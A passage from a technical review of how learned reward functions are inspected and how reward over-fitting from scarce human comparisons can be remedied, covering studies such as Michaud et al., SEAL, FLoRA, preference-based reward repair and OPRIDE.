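A slice is the closest thing to an ordinary heatmap. In the feeding task, someone could take a recorded state, vary only the spoon's height and front-to-back position, and see the reward keep rising behind the mouth. But ten inputs form 45 pairs, and each slice holds only for the chosen values of the other eight inputs. A reward for spinning that appears only when the arm is folded would not show up in a slice drawn with the arm stretched out.

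Plotting reward over time along a real trajectory avoids impossible states. The most useful trajectory to plot is one from a policy trained on the learned reward, since it shows which steps contribute to that policy's return. Potential shaping can make such a plot hard to read, so simplifying the reward first may help.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied several of these methods in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They recommend using saliency maps to form guesses about a reward and counterfactual inputs to test those guesses. They found that four more elaborate methods worked poorly, including Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs.

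The learned rewards came from a network trained by regression on the exact true reward at every step of an expert's trajectories. These labels give much more information than comparisons do, so any errors can't be due to vague labels.

One reward network was trained on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network took two 11 × 11 images as input, showing the grid before and after a step. The true reward is 1 if the agent covers a block that was visible before the step, and 0 otherwise. Computing this reward requires the earlier image, because the agent hides the block when it reaches it.

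The saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the later image, so it couldn't be following the true rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was 0 if a goal block was visible in the later image and 1 if none was. They tested this with images that never occur in the game:

- With no goal block anywhere, the learned reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
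- With two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it was close to 0 instead of 1.
- With many goal blocks, it was a large negative number.

An ordinary heatmap would have missed this error. The agent and the block can be arranged in at most 242 ways, so drawing them all was easy, but the wrong rule gives the right answer in every one because the only block disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it. Counterfactual inputs can therefore reveal errors that don't appear even in a complete map of the training environment.

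### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps to inspect learned rewards for Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the reward depended mostly on the ball's position, which makes sense. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display.

The difference comes from timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame as the reward, so the network can predict the reward from a change in those pixels, without recognising digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for the network to use.

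Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen and plotted the learned rewards over time. The Breakout reward stayed the same, while the Seaquest reward became much noisier. Judging by these plots, the Breakout reward looks sound and the Seaquest reward looks seriously flawed. They also trained policies on both rewards, with and without the score displayed, and evaluated them using the true reward.

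| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the display lowered every return, even for policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the noisy Seaquest reward earned a larger share of the true-reward policies' return without the display than with it. Policies trained on the sensible-looking Breakout reward earned less than 40% of the return of those trained on the true reward. The table gives one return per setting and no measure of chance variation, and poor policy training may explain part of the gap. Still, nobody could have predicted these returns from the occlusion maps.

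### False alarms and missed faults

The grid experiment gave a clearer false alarm. When Michaud and colleagues put goal blocks in both corners and kept the same learned reward, its values became badly wrong. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly negative values everywhere else. A policy trained on it still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal earned more than any other step, which was enough in this task.

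They attribute this to existing inspection methods treating all changes in a reward's output as equally important. Suppose three states have rewards of 10, 9.9 and 0. Multiplying all three by 100 changes the first by 990 but has no effect on behaviour. Swapping the first two changes each by only 0.1, but it makes an agent that can choose any state pick the wrong one. A method that looks for large changes would flag the multiplication, which is harmless, and might miss the swap.

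Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods find major differences but also many irrelevant ones. They also warn of a false sense of security, since the methods may not reveal a fault. Despite the two-goal result, the learned reward is not safe, because it would send an agent to the goal-destroying object mentioned earlier.

When a reward is fitted to few comparisons, a strange saliency map is a reason to run a retraining test but cannot replace one. Inspection is most useful after a policy has failed, when it can help find the cause.

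### Explaining a reward with contrasting trajectories

People often understand a judgement better when they see what would have changed it. Wehner (2023) applied this idea to learned rewards in a master's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Delft University of Technology). Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start in the same state but continue with different actions, and gives the average learned reward for each. For example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2, which suggests that the reward penalises swerving.

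The number of possible pairs is huge, so the method scores them on six criteria:

- a large difference in reward;
- similar trajectories;
- variety compared with earlier explanations;
- a starting state in which the choice of action matters;
- a realistic alternative, meaning one with a high learned reward;
- short trajectories.

Wehner compared three ways of generating pairs. One was a tree search, which tries many continuations and keeps exploring the promising ones. Another forced three deviations from the original trajectory and then let the policy continue. The baseline chose actions at random.

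The test environment was a burning building on a 6 × 6 grid, where an agent rescues seven people and can use a fire extinguisher. The learned reward came from 1,000 expert demonstrations, not comparisons.

The "user" in the test was a neural network, not a person. It received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, learned from 800 explanations, and then predicted the rewards of new trajectories. The table shows the correlation between its predictions and the learned reward on a test set that mixed explanations from all three methods.

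| Explanations from | Predicting each reward | Predicting the difference within a pair | Seconds per explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 0.60 | 0.59 | 14.86 |
| Deviating, then continuing | 0.51 | 0.53 | 5.46 |
| Random actions | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

On new explanations from the method used in training, the network reached a correlation of at least 0.95 in all three cases, even with random actions. Like held-out accuracy, this easier test did not reveal how little the network had learned about other trajectories. The best correlation on those, 0.60, accounts for only 36% of the variation in reward.

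Wehner notes that showing a person 800 explanations would be impractical, but hopes that people would need fewer. A later paper on the same experiments, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024), acknowledges that the experiments don't prove the explanations are informative for humans. The best criteria may also be different for people than for the network. Short trajectories made little difference to the network but may help people, who can compare only a few things at once.

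Studies with human participants provide some evidence for related methods. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2024) showed people both what an agent did and what would have happened after a different action. Participants understood the agent's preferences significantly better when they also saw its expected return broken down by type of reward. That breakdown requires a reward with named parts, which a network fitted to comparisons normally lacks.

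In the user study of *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 64% of participants said that reading the reward functions alone was their least favorite way to choose between them. Several preferred seeing the trajectories together with the alignment coefficient. The functions in the study were written by hand, so they were much easier to read than a neural network.

### Mapping one-word answers

Text has no natural axes to draw, but it is possible to score every one-token answer to a prompt. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The scores cover all one-token answers to that prompt, which are a tiny part of the text each model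 can score.

The maps differed a lot, even between two models from the same developer. One, built on Google's Gemma, gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", while the other, built on Meta's Llama, ranked "freedom" first. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because those words often appear in rejected answers in the training data.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between the models and the people, and 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. Some of this disagreement may come from the task, since the website showed pictures and asked people for their own ranking.

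Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are common. The effect remained in some models after the analysis accounted for this, and in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. How common a word is has little to do with whether it is a good answer, so Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect carries over from pretraining, when the underlying language model learns to predict text.

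### Features of longer answers

Longer answers are too numerous to list, so researchers usually describe them by features such as length or politeness. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the texts in 160,800 comparisons for 19 features, then a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same. Harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before the reward model was trained on these comparisons, and 2.09 points higher afterwards.

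The trained reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of these comparisons, so it had not memorised them all. Many of these disagreements may reflect ambiguous or mistaken human labels rather than errors in the reward. Where the reward model disagreed with the human both before and after training, the labelling model agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model agreed with the human both times.

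Revel and colleagues also created counterfactual inputs for text by rewriting answers and scoring them again. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made the reward model disagree with people more. *RewardExplainer* (2026) combines the two approaches. A model proposes explanations for the reward model's scores, and counterfactual tests filter out the ones that fail. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six features that a policy might exploit, including padding, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

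*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such tendencies directly. Its models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. People also like some structure, so these figures alone don't prove a fault. But for vague answers and jargon, the models were miscalibrated in more than half of cases. The study also looked for the source of these biases in the training data.

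Other methods examine individual words or the network's internal features. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, estimated how much each word contributed to a score and concluded that safety in context and supportive phrasing mattered more than isolated keywords. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward from internal features meant to have recognisable meanings. A language model checks this by giving the texts that activate a feature a consistency rating from 1 to 5.

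### What a reward model memorises

None of these methods distinguishes a general rule from a memorised comparison. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tried to do so by retraining the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, so that each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five. A comparison's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on it give to the human's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.60, the score is 0.35.

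Memorisation was strongest on comparisons where users had rated one answer far above the other. Training widened the reward gap between the two answers in these comparisons without improving predictions much on others. An ideal reward model would learn general rules from such easy comparisons and memorise only the difficult exceptions.

The reward models also learned accidental features of the datasets. In one dataset, where answers came from 21 language models, which model wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of memorisation after the difference in ratings. In the other, the reward models did worse on unseen comparisons from people recruited in a second wave. The reward models generally favoured longer and more compliant answers, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

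These associations have not been proven causal, and five held-out runs per comparison give only a rough estimate. The datasets had 57,900 and 137,000 comparisons, so the study did not test scarce data. Verhoeven and colleagues name the computation needed for retraining as a major weakness of the method, but retraining would take much less with a few hundred comparisons and a small network. The method could then show which choices the reward model had merely memorised, but not where its values are wrong in parts of the state space without any comparisons.

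### Inspection when comparisons are few

None of these methods for language models appears to have been tested on whether it can detect over-fitting in a reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) comes closest. It scored individual tokens with reward models trained on different amounts of preference data. Models built on Llama started out favouring words about agency (such as independence and achievement), while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion (connection with others). This matches the "freedom" and "love" that Christian and colleagues found.

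More preference data reduced the difference, and the source of the data mattered little. But some models still showed a large difference after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model. The study covers only these two kinds of value and says that correcting many biases at once may take even more data.

With few comparisons, much of a language reward model's behavior probably comes from pretraining. This could make it more sensible than the maze network on answers that nobody compared, or give it preferences that nobody expressed. A simple way to look for such preferences would be to train two reward models on the same comparisons, each built on a different language model, and have both score the same answers. Where the two disagree, the comparisons were not enough to determine the reward, but they may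 still share a bias where they agree.

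## Trials of remedies for scarce comparisons

A small set of comparisons leaves parts of the state space uncovered, where the reward model can take many different values. If this explains reward over-fitting, better coverage or a more constrained reward model should produce better policies from the same number of labels. Two earlier results fit this explanation. Spreading 100 human choices over 4,115 pairs helped in the maze, and averaging five networks removed false peaks in the two-room grid. Trials of four newer methods provide further tests.

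### Softening the labels of rare pairs

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing for cases like their three-option example, in which one wrong label sent a reward to infinity. Ordinary training changes only the rewards, but iterative data smoothing also changes the labels:

1. Give all options the same starting reward. Label each comparison 1 if its first option won and 0 if it lost.
2. Take one training step on the rewards, with step size α.
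3. Move each label a fraction β of the way towards the probability the model now predicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards stop changing.

The rewards in a pair change at a speed proportional to α times the pair's share of the comparisons, while every label changes at speed β. With a suitable β, a common pair's rewards fit its labels before the labels change much, whereas a rare pair's label changes first and its rewards hardly change.

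In the three-option example, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the wrong label is on option 3's only comparison with option 1. The table shows the values the learned rewards converge to for α = 0.1 and three values of β.

| β | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Policy picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.00 | Option 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | −0.52 | 0.06 | Option 1 |
| 0.00001 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.49 | Option 3 |

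With the middle value of β, the gap between options 1 and 2 is 0.97, close to the true gap of 1, and the label for option 3's win has softened from 1 to 0.40. A much larger β also shrinks the gap for the common pair, while a much smaller β leaves the wrong label to determine the policy.

The method can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. If option 3 were the best, the data could be the same, and the policy would still pick option 1. Smoothing therefore helps when the best options appear in many comparisons.

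In the algorithm as Zhu and colleagues write it, the labels for wins and losses both move towards the same prediction, so the process can settle wherever labels and predictions agree, as in the table. They also prove that it can settle only when all rewards are equal, which would mean that someone has to stop it at the right moment, but their proof treats the two kinds of label as symmetric throughout training.

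Ordinary fitting also over-fitted in the 60-comparison simulation where the pessimistic method did. The test loss of iterative data smoothing fell until it converged, and its policy reached the highest true reward as the KL penalty weakened. But this was a single run on a problem based on the example that motivated the method.

The neural-network experiment used reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. The answers came from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, but the human labels were replaced with those of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was treated as the true reward. Ordinary training began to over-fit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss with smoothing kept falling.

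Zhu and colleagues then trained a policy on the best checkpoint from each method. The policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary training but kept rising with smoothing. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods had only slightly different test loss and accuracy, but their policies still differed clearly in true reward. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons, so the experiment supports smoothing in general but not specifically as a remedy for small datasets.

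### Changing an existing reward with fewer parameters

Sometimes a robot already has a good reward model, and its owner wants to change only how it does the task. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 20 to 400 comparisons. In one task, a robot arm that could already close a drawer had to learn to close it from the right-hand side.

Fine-tuning the whole reward model on the new comparisons often damaged the original behaviour. The arm learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

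FLoRA freezes the original network and trains a small addition to each hidden layer. A layer that connects 256 units to 256 others has 65,536 weights. To these, FLoRA adds the product of a 256 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 256 matrix, which together have 8,192 weights, an eighth as many. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged at first. FLoRA has far less freedom to change the network than full fine-tuning does, although 8,192 weights is still a lot for 200 comparisons.

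A second baseline, co-training, trained the whole network on a mix of the old and new comparisons. The study therefore tests both parts of the diagnosis, since co-training restores the coverage that the new comparisons lack, while FLoRA limits how the network can change. The table shows the average return on the original task over five seeds, using the smaller of the two dataset sizes tried for each task.

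| Task | New comparisons | Fine-tuning | Co-training | FLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a drawer | 200 | 2,971 | 2,432 | 3,576 |
| Press a button | 200 | 210 | 1,035 | 1,044 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 200 | 393 | 952 | 1,134 |
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 328 | 561 | 482 |
| Two-legged running | 20 | 210 | 294 | 429 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 99 | 123 | 166 |

FLoRA kept more of the original return than fine-tuning in all 12 settings, including those with larger datasets, and co-training did so in 11. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Combining FLoRA with SURF, a method that labels extra pairs with the model's own confident predictions, gave a higher original return than SURF alone in all 12 settings.

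The results for the new style were more mixed. FLoRA beat fine-tuning in eight settings and lost in four. With 200 comparisons in the drawer task, its style return was −94, compared with −18 for fine-tuning. FLoRA may therefore have preserved the original return partly because it learned less of the new style. In the running task, giving the added weights more influence improved the style but lowered the original return.

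Marta and colleagues inspected the learned rewards for the drawer task by drawing a kind of reward heatmap with t-SNE, a method that places similar high-dimensional points near each other on a flat page. After fine-tuning, only a narrow region had a high reward, which is one of the signs of over-fitting described earlier. After FLoRA, the reward stayed closer to its original pattern. However, a point's position in such a plot has no physical meaning, so readers cannot trace the robot's route across it.

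The experimenters also measured the EPIC distance from the original reward, which was 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.311 for co-training and 0.327 for fine-tuning. These distances correspond to correlations of about 0.91, 0.81 and 0.79. But the original reward doesn't include the new style, so a method that ignored the new comparisons would have scored a perfect 0. The sum of the original and style rewards, which the experimenters knew, would have been a better target.

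A program supplied the labels in both the simulated tasks and the two tests on real robots, with about 10% errors in the simulated tasks. Marta and colleagues say they noticed no difference in the robot tests when they answered the questions themselves. After 100 comparisons, a four-legged robot reached its position beside a person in 13 of 20 attempts with FLoRA, 15 with SURF and 2 with fine-tuning. It nearly collided in 2 attempts with FLoRA, 8 with SURF and 4 with fine-tuning. In the other test, a robot arm pushed a drawer further with FLoRA than with the baselines, but no method closed it.

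The rewards also needed more data than the new comparisons alone. The original reward models had already learned from 500 comparisons in the walking and running tasks, 5,000 in the drawer task and 20,000 in the button tasks.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

Preference-Based Reward Repair, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, starts from a reward function that a person wrote. Such a function is often correct for most steps and badly wrong for a few. In the tomato grid, for example, it also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the traffic task, it rewards high average speed, so self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep other cars off the highway.

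The method learns a correction and adds it to the hand-written reward. It also needs a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations.

1. Train a policy on the current reward. The correction starts at zero.
2. Collect k trajectories from this policy and k from the reference policy, and label all k² pairs that combine one of each.
3. Refit the correction to all comparisons collected so far.
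4. Repeat.

An ordinary loss can fit a preference for the reference trajectory either by raising that trajectory's reward or by lowering the other's. The repair method adds two penalties that favour lowering the other's reward. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the first penalty keeps the correction small on both trajectories. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the second keeps the correction small on the preferred trajectory, so most of the change lowers the rejected trajectory's reward. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

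In the tomato grid, the agent's behavior depended on whether the correction raised or lowered rewards. The reference policy watered only three tomatoes, but people would still prefer that to standing at the sprinkler. With the ordinary loss, the correction raised the rewards along the reference policy's path, so the agent went to those three tomatoes and ignored the others. When the penalties were added, the correction mainly lowered the reward for the sprinkler, so the agent still had a reason to visit every tomato.

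In the best case, one comparison is enough to lead the agent to the best state. For example, an agent might choose among 100 final states using a hand-written reward that ranks state 1 first and state 100 second, although state 100 is actually best. The reference policy goes to state 2, which is better than state 1. One comparison of states 1 and 2 lowers the reward of state 1, so the agent chooses state 100 instead. With random pairs, the number of comparisons needed would be proportional to the number of states. The example depends on the hand-written reward ranking the best state above all the others except state 1.

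Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method with three seeds on the tomato grid and on simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. After two rounds, it beat every baseline except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline in every task. One baseline learned a correction with the ordinary loss, using the pairs it was least certain about.

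Removing parts of the method helps separate the two causes. Without the penalties, performance was lower and less stable in all four tasks, which suggests that too much freedom was part of the problem. When two baselines used the same penalties but kept their own ways of choosing pairs, they needed more comparisons than the full method in every task except traffic.

A reference policy with random weights worked about as well as the realistic ones, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy only has to cover different states and actions from the policy being corrected. When half of each batch instead compared two trajectories from the same trained policy, learning became less efficient or less stable in three tasks, though the pandemic policy eventually improved.

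The method used far more comparisons than a person could easily supply. Each round needed 361 for the tomato grid, 361 for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, so the two-round results required between 722 and 12,482. The method needed fewer trajectories than comparisons, because 79 trajectories from each policy are enough for 6,241 pairs. A program generated all the labels from the true returns.

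The method also works best if the hand-written reward is too generous. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the tomato grid a reward that punished visits to three of the nine tomatoes, the repair still succeeded but needed more comparisons. They prove that, with unlimited data and perfectly consistent choices based on regret, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy, which is a weak guarantee if the reference policy is random.

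### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels are scarce, another option is to spend them on pairs that are likely to change the policy. *OPRIDE* does this with a fixed dataset of unlabelled trajectories and, in its main experiments, only 10 simulated comparisons per task. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train two reward models on the comparisons collected so far, and then a value function for each. The next comparison is the pair of trajectories A and B with the largest

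|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the values under the two models.

Suppose the first model gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 4, while the second gives them 5 and 9. The expression equals |5 − (−5)| = 10, and one comparison can show which model ranks them correctly. If the second model instead gives them 12 and 6, the expression equals 0. A comparison would then do little to decide between the models, because their values differ but the difference between A and B is the same in both.

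An older approach picks pairs to label on which the reward models disagree. This can waste labels on uncertain rewards that don't affect the best policy. If two actions both lead to a dead end, for instance, nobody needs to know which is slightly better.

OPRIDE also gives future rewards less weight where the learned values are uncertain. It lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each training batch on which the value estimates disagree most. A mistakenly high reward after such a step then has less influence on the policy. Like the pessimistic methods described earlier, this limits the damage from rewards that the data barely support.

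Yang and colleagues tested the choice of pairs separately on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, always using 10 comparisons and the lower discount factor. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the average scores were 58 with random pairs, 57 with pairs on which the reward models disagreed and 83 with OPRIDE's pairs. Since the number of labels was the same, this is good evidence that which pairs are labelled matters. The lower discount factor helped less, raising the average with random pairs from 46 for a standard method to 58.

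The paper also compares lowering the discount factor with penalising uncertain rewards directly, and reports that lowering the discount factor works much better. But the scores the paper gives for the reward penalty are identical to those it gives elsewhere for a different method with random pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the discount factor.

Good policy scores are weaker evidence about the learned reward here than in a retraining test, because offline reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to the dataset. In each robot-arm dataset, 50 of the 1,000 trajectories came from a competent scripted policy with added noise, and the other 950 came from a version of it that often acted at random. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere and with the true reward multiplied by −1.

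| Task | Zero reward | Reversed true reward | OPRIDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a coffee cup | 7.6 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Take an object apart | 9.3 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

In the coffee and sweeping tasks, the learned reward clearly helped a lot. In "push", it was hardly better than no reward, and in "soccer" it was hardly better than the opposite of the true reward. All four baselines scored between 2 and 31 in "push", so a reward learned from 10 comparisons can be worse than a reward of zero. Over-fitting would produce this kind of result, but the policy scores alone can't confirm that it was the cause.

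Ten comparisons were not always enough for OPRIDE either. In a separate set of runs, its score in "push" rose from 51 with 10 comparisons to 77 with 20 and 84 with 100. In the coffee task, more comparisons made almost no difference.

Yang and colleagues also used real human labels for five Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, and OPRIDE had the highest score in every game. In Breakout, it scored 257, compared with 154 for the best baseline. OPRIDE chose the pairs, but it is unclear whether the baselines learned from the same pairs or chose their own. If they used OPRIDE's pairs, the experiment did not compare ways of choosing pairs. It also used up to 750 labels per game, so it provides little evidence about learning from 10.

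### What each remedy takes for granted

| Method | Comparisons | Source of labels | What else it needs | Check on the learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative data smoothing | 60 in the small simulation | Simulated | Good options among those compared often | Held-out loss |
| FLoRA | 20 to 400 | Simulated | A reward model already trained on 500 to 20,000 comparisons | t-SNE plot and EPIC distance from the original reward |
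| Preference-Based Reward Repair | 361 to 6,241 per round | Simulated | A hand-written reward, a reference policy and new trajectories | Retraining |
| OPRIDE | 10 per robot-arm task; 50 per person for each Atari game | Simulated; human for Atari | A large unlabelled dataset that includes good behaviour | None, only policy scores |

The extra requirements make it hard to rank the methods by their comparison counts. FLoRA and the repair method start with most of the reward already in place, and OPRIDE starts with examples of competent behaviour. An agent with only 100 human choices between random walks, as in the maze of Ward and colleagues, has neither.

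Iterative data smoothing needs the least preparation, but the maze data had no common pairs to contrast with rare ones because the person saw each pair at most once. Smoothing could still use the network's predictions to make a label less certain when the person's choice conflicts with many similar ones, but nobody has tested this in the maze. FLoRA would need a reward model from a related maze. OPRIDE could choose better pairs, but none of the short random walks available to it would contain a complete route to the goal.

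The repair method may suit the maze best. It could use the distance formula that served as the true reward as its hand-written starting point, since the formula's main fault is that it overvalues dead ends near the goal. A person watching the videos would prefer an agent that found the way out, and the correction could then lower the reward for the dead end. The method would need new trajectories after each round, and at least one would have to get past the dead end.
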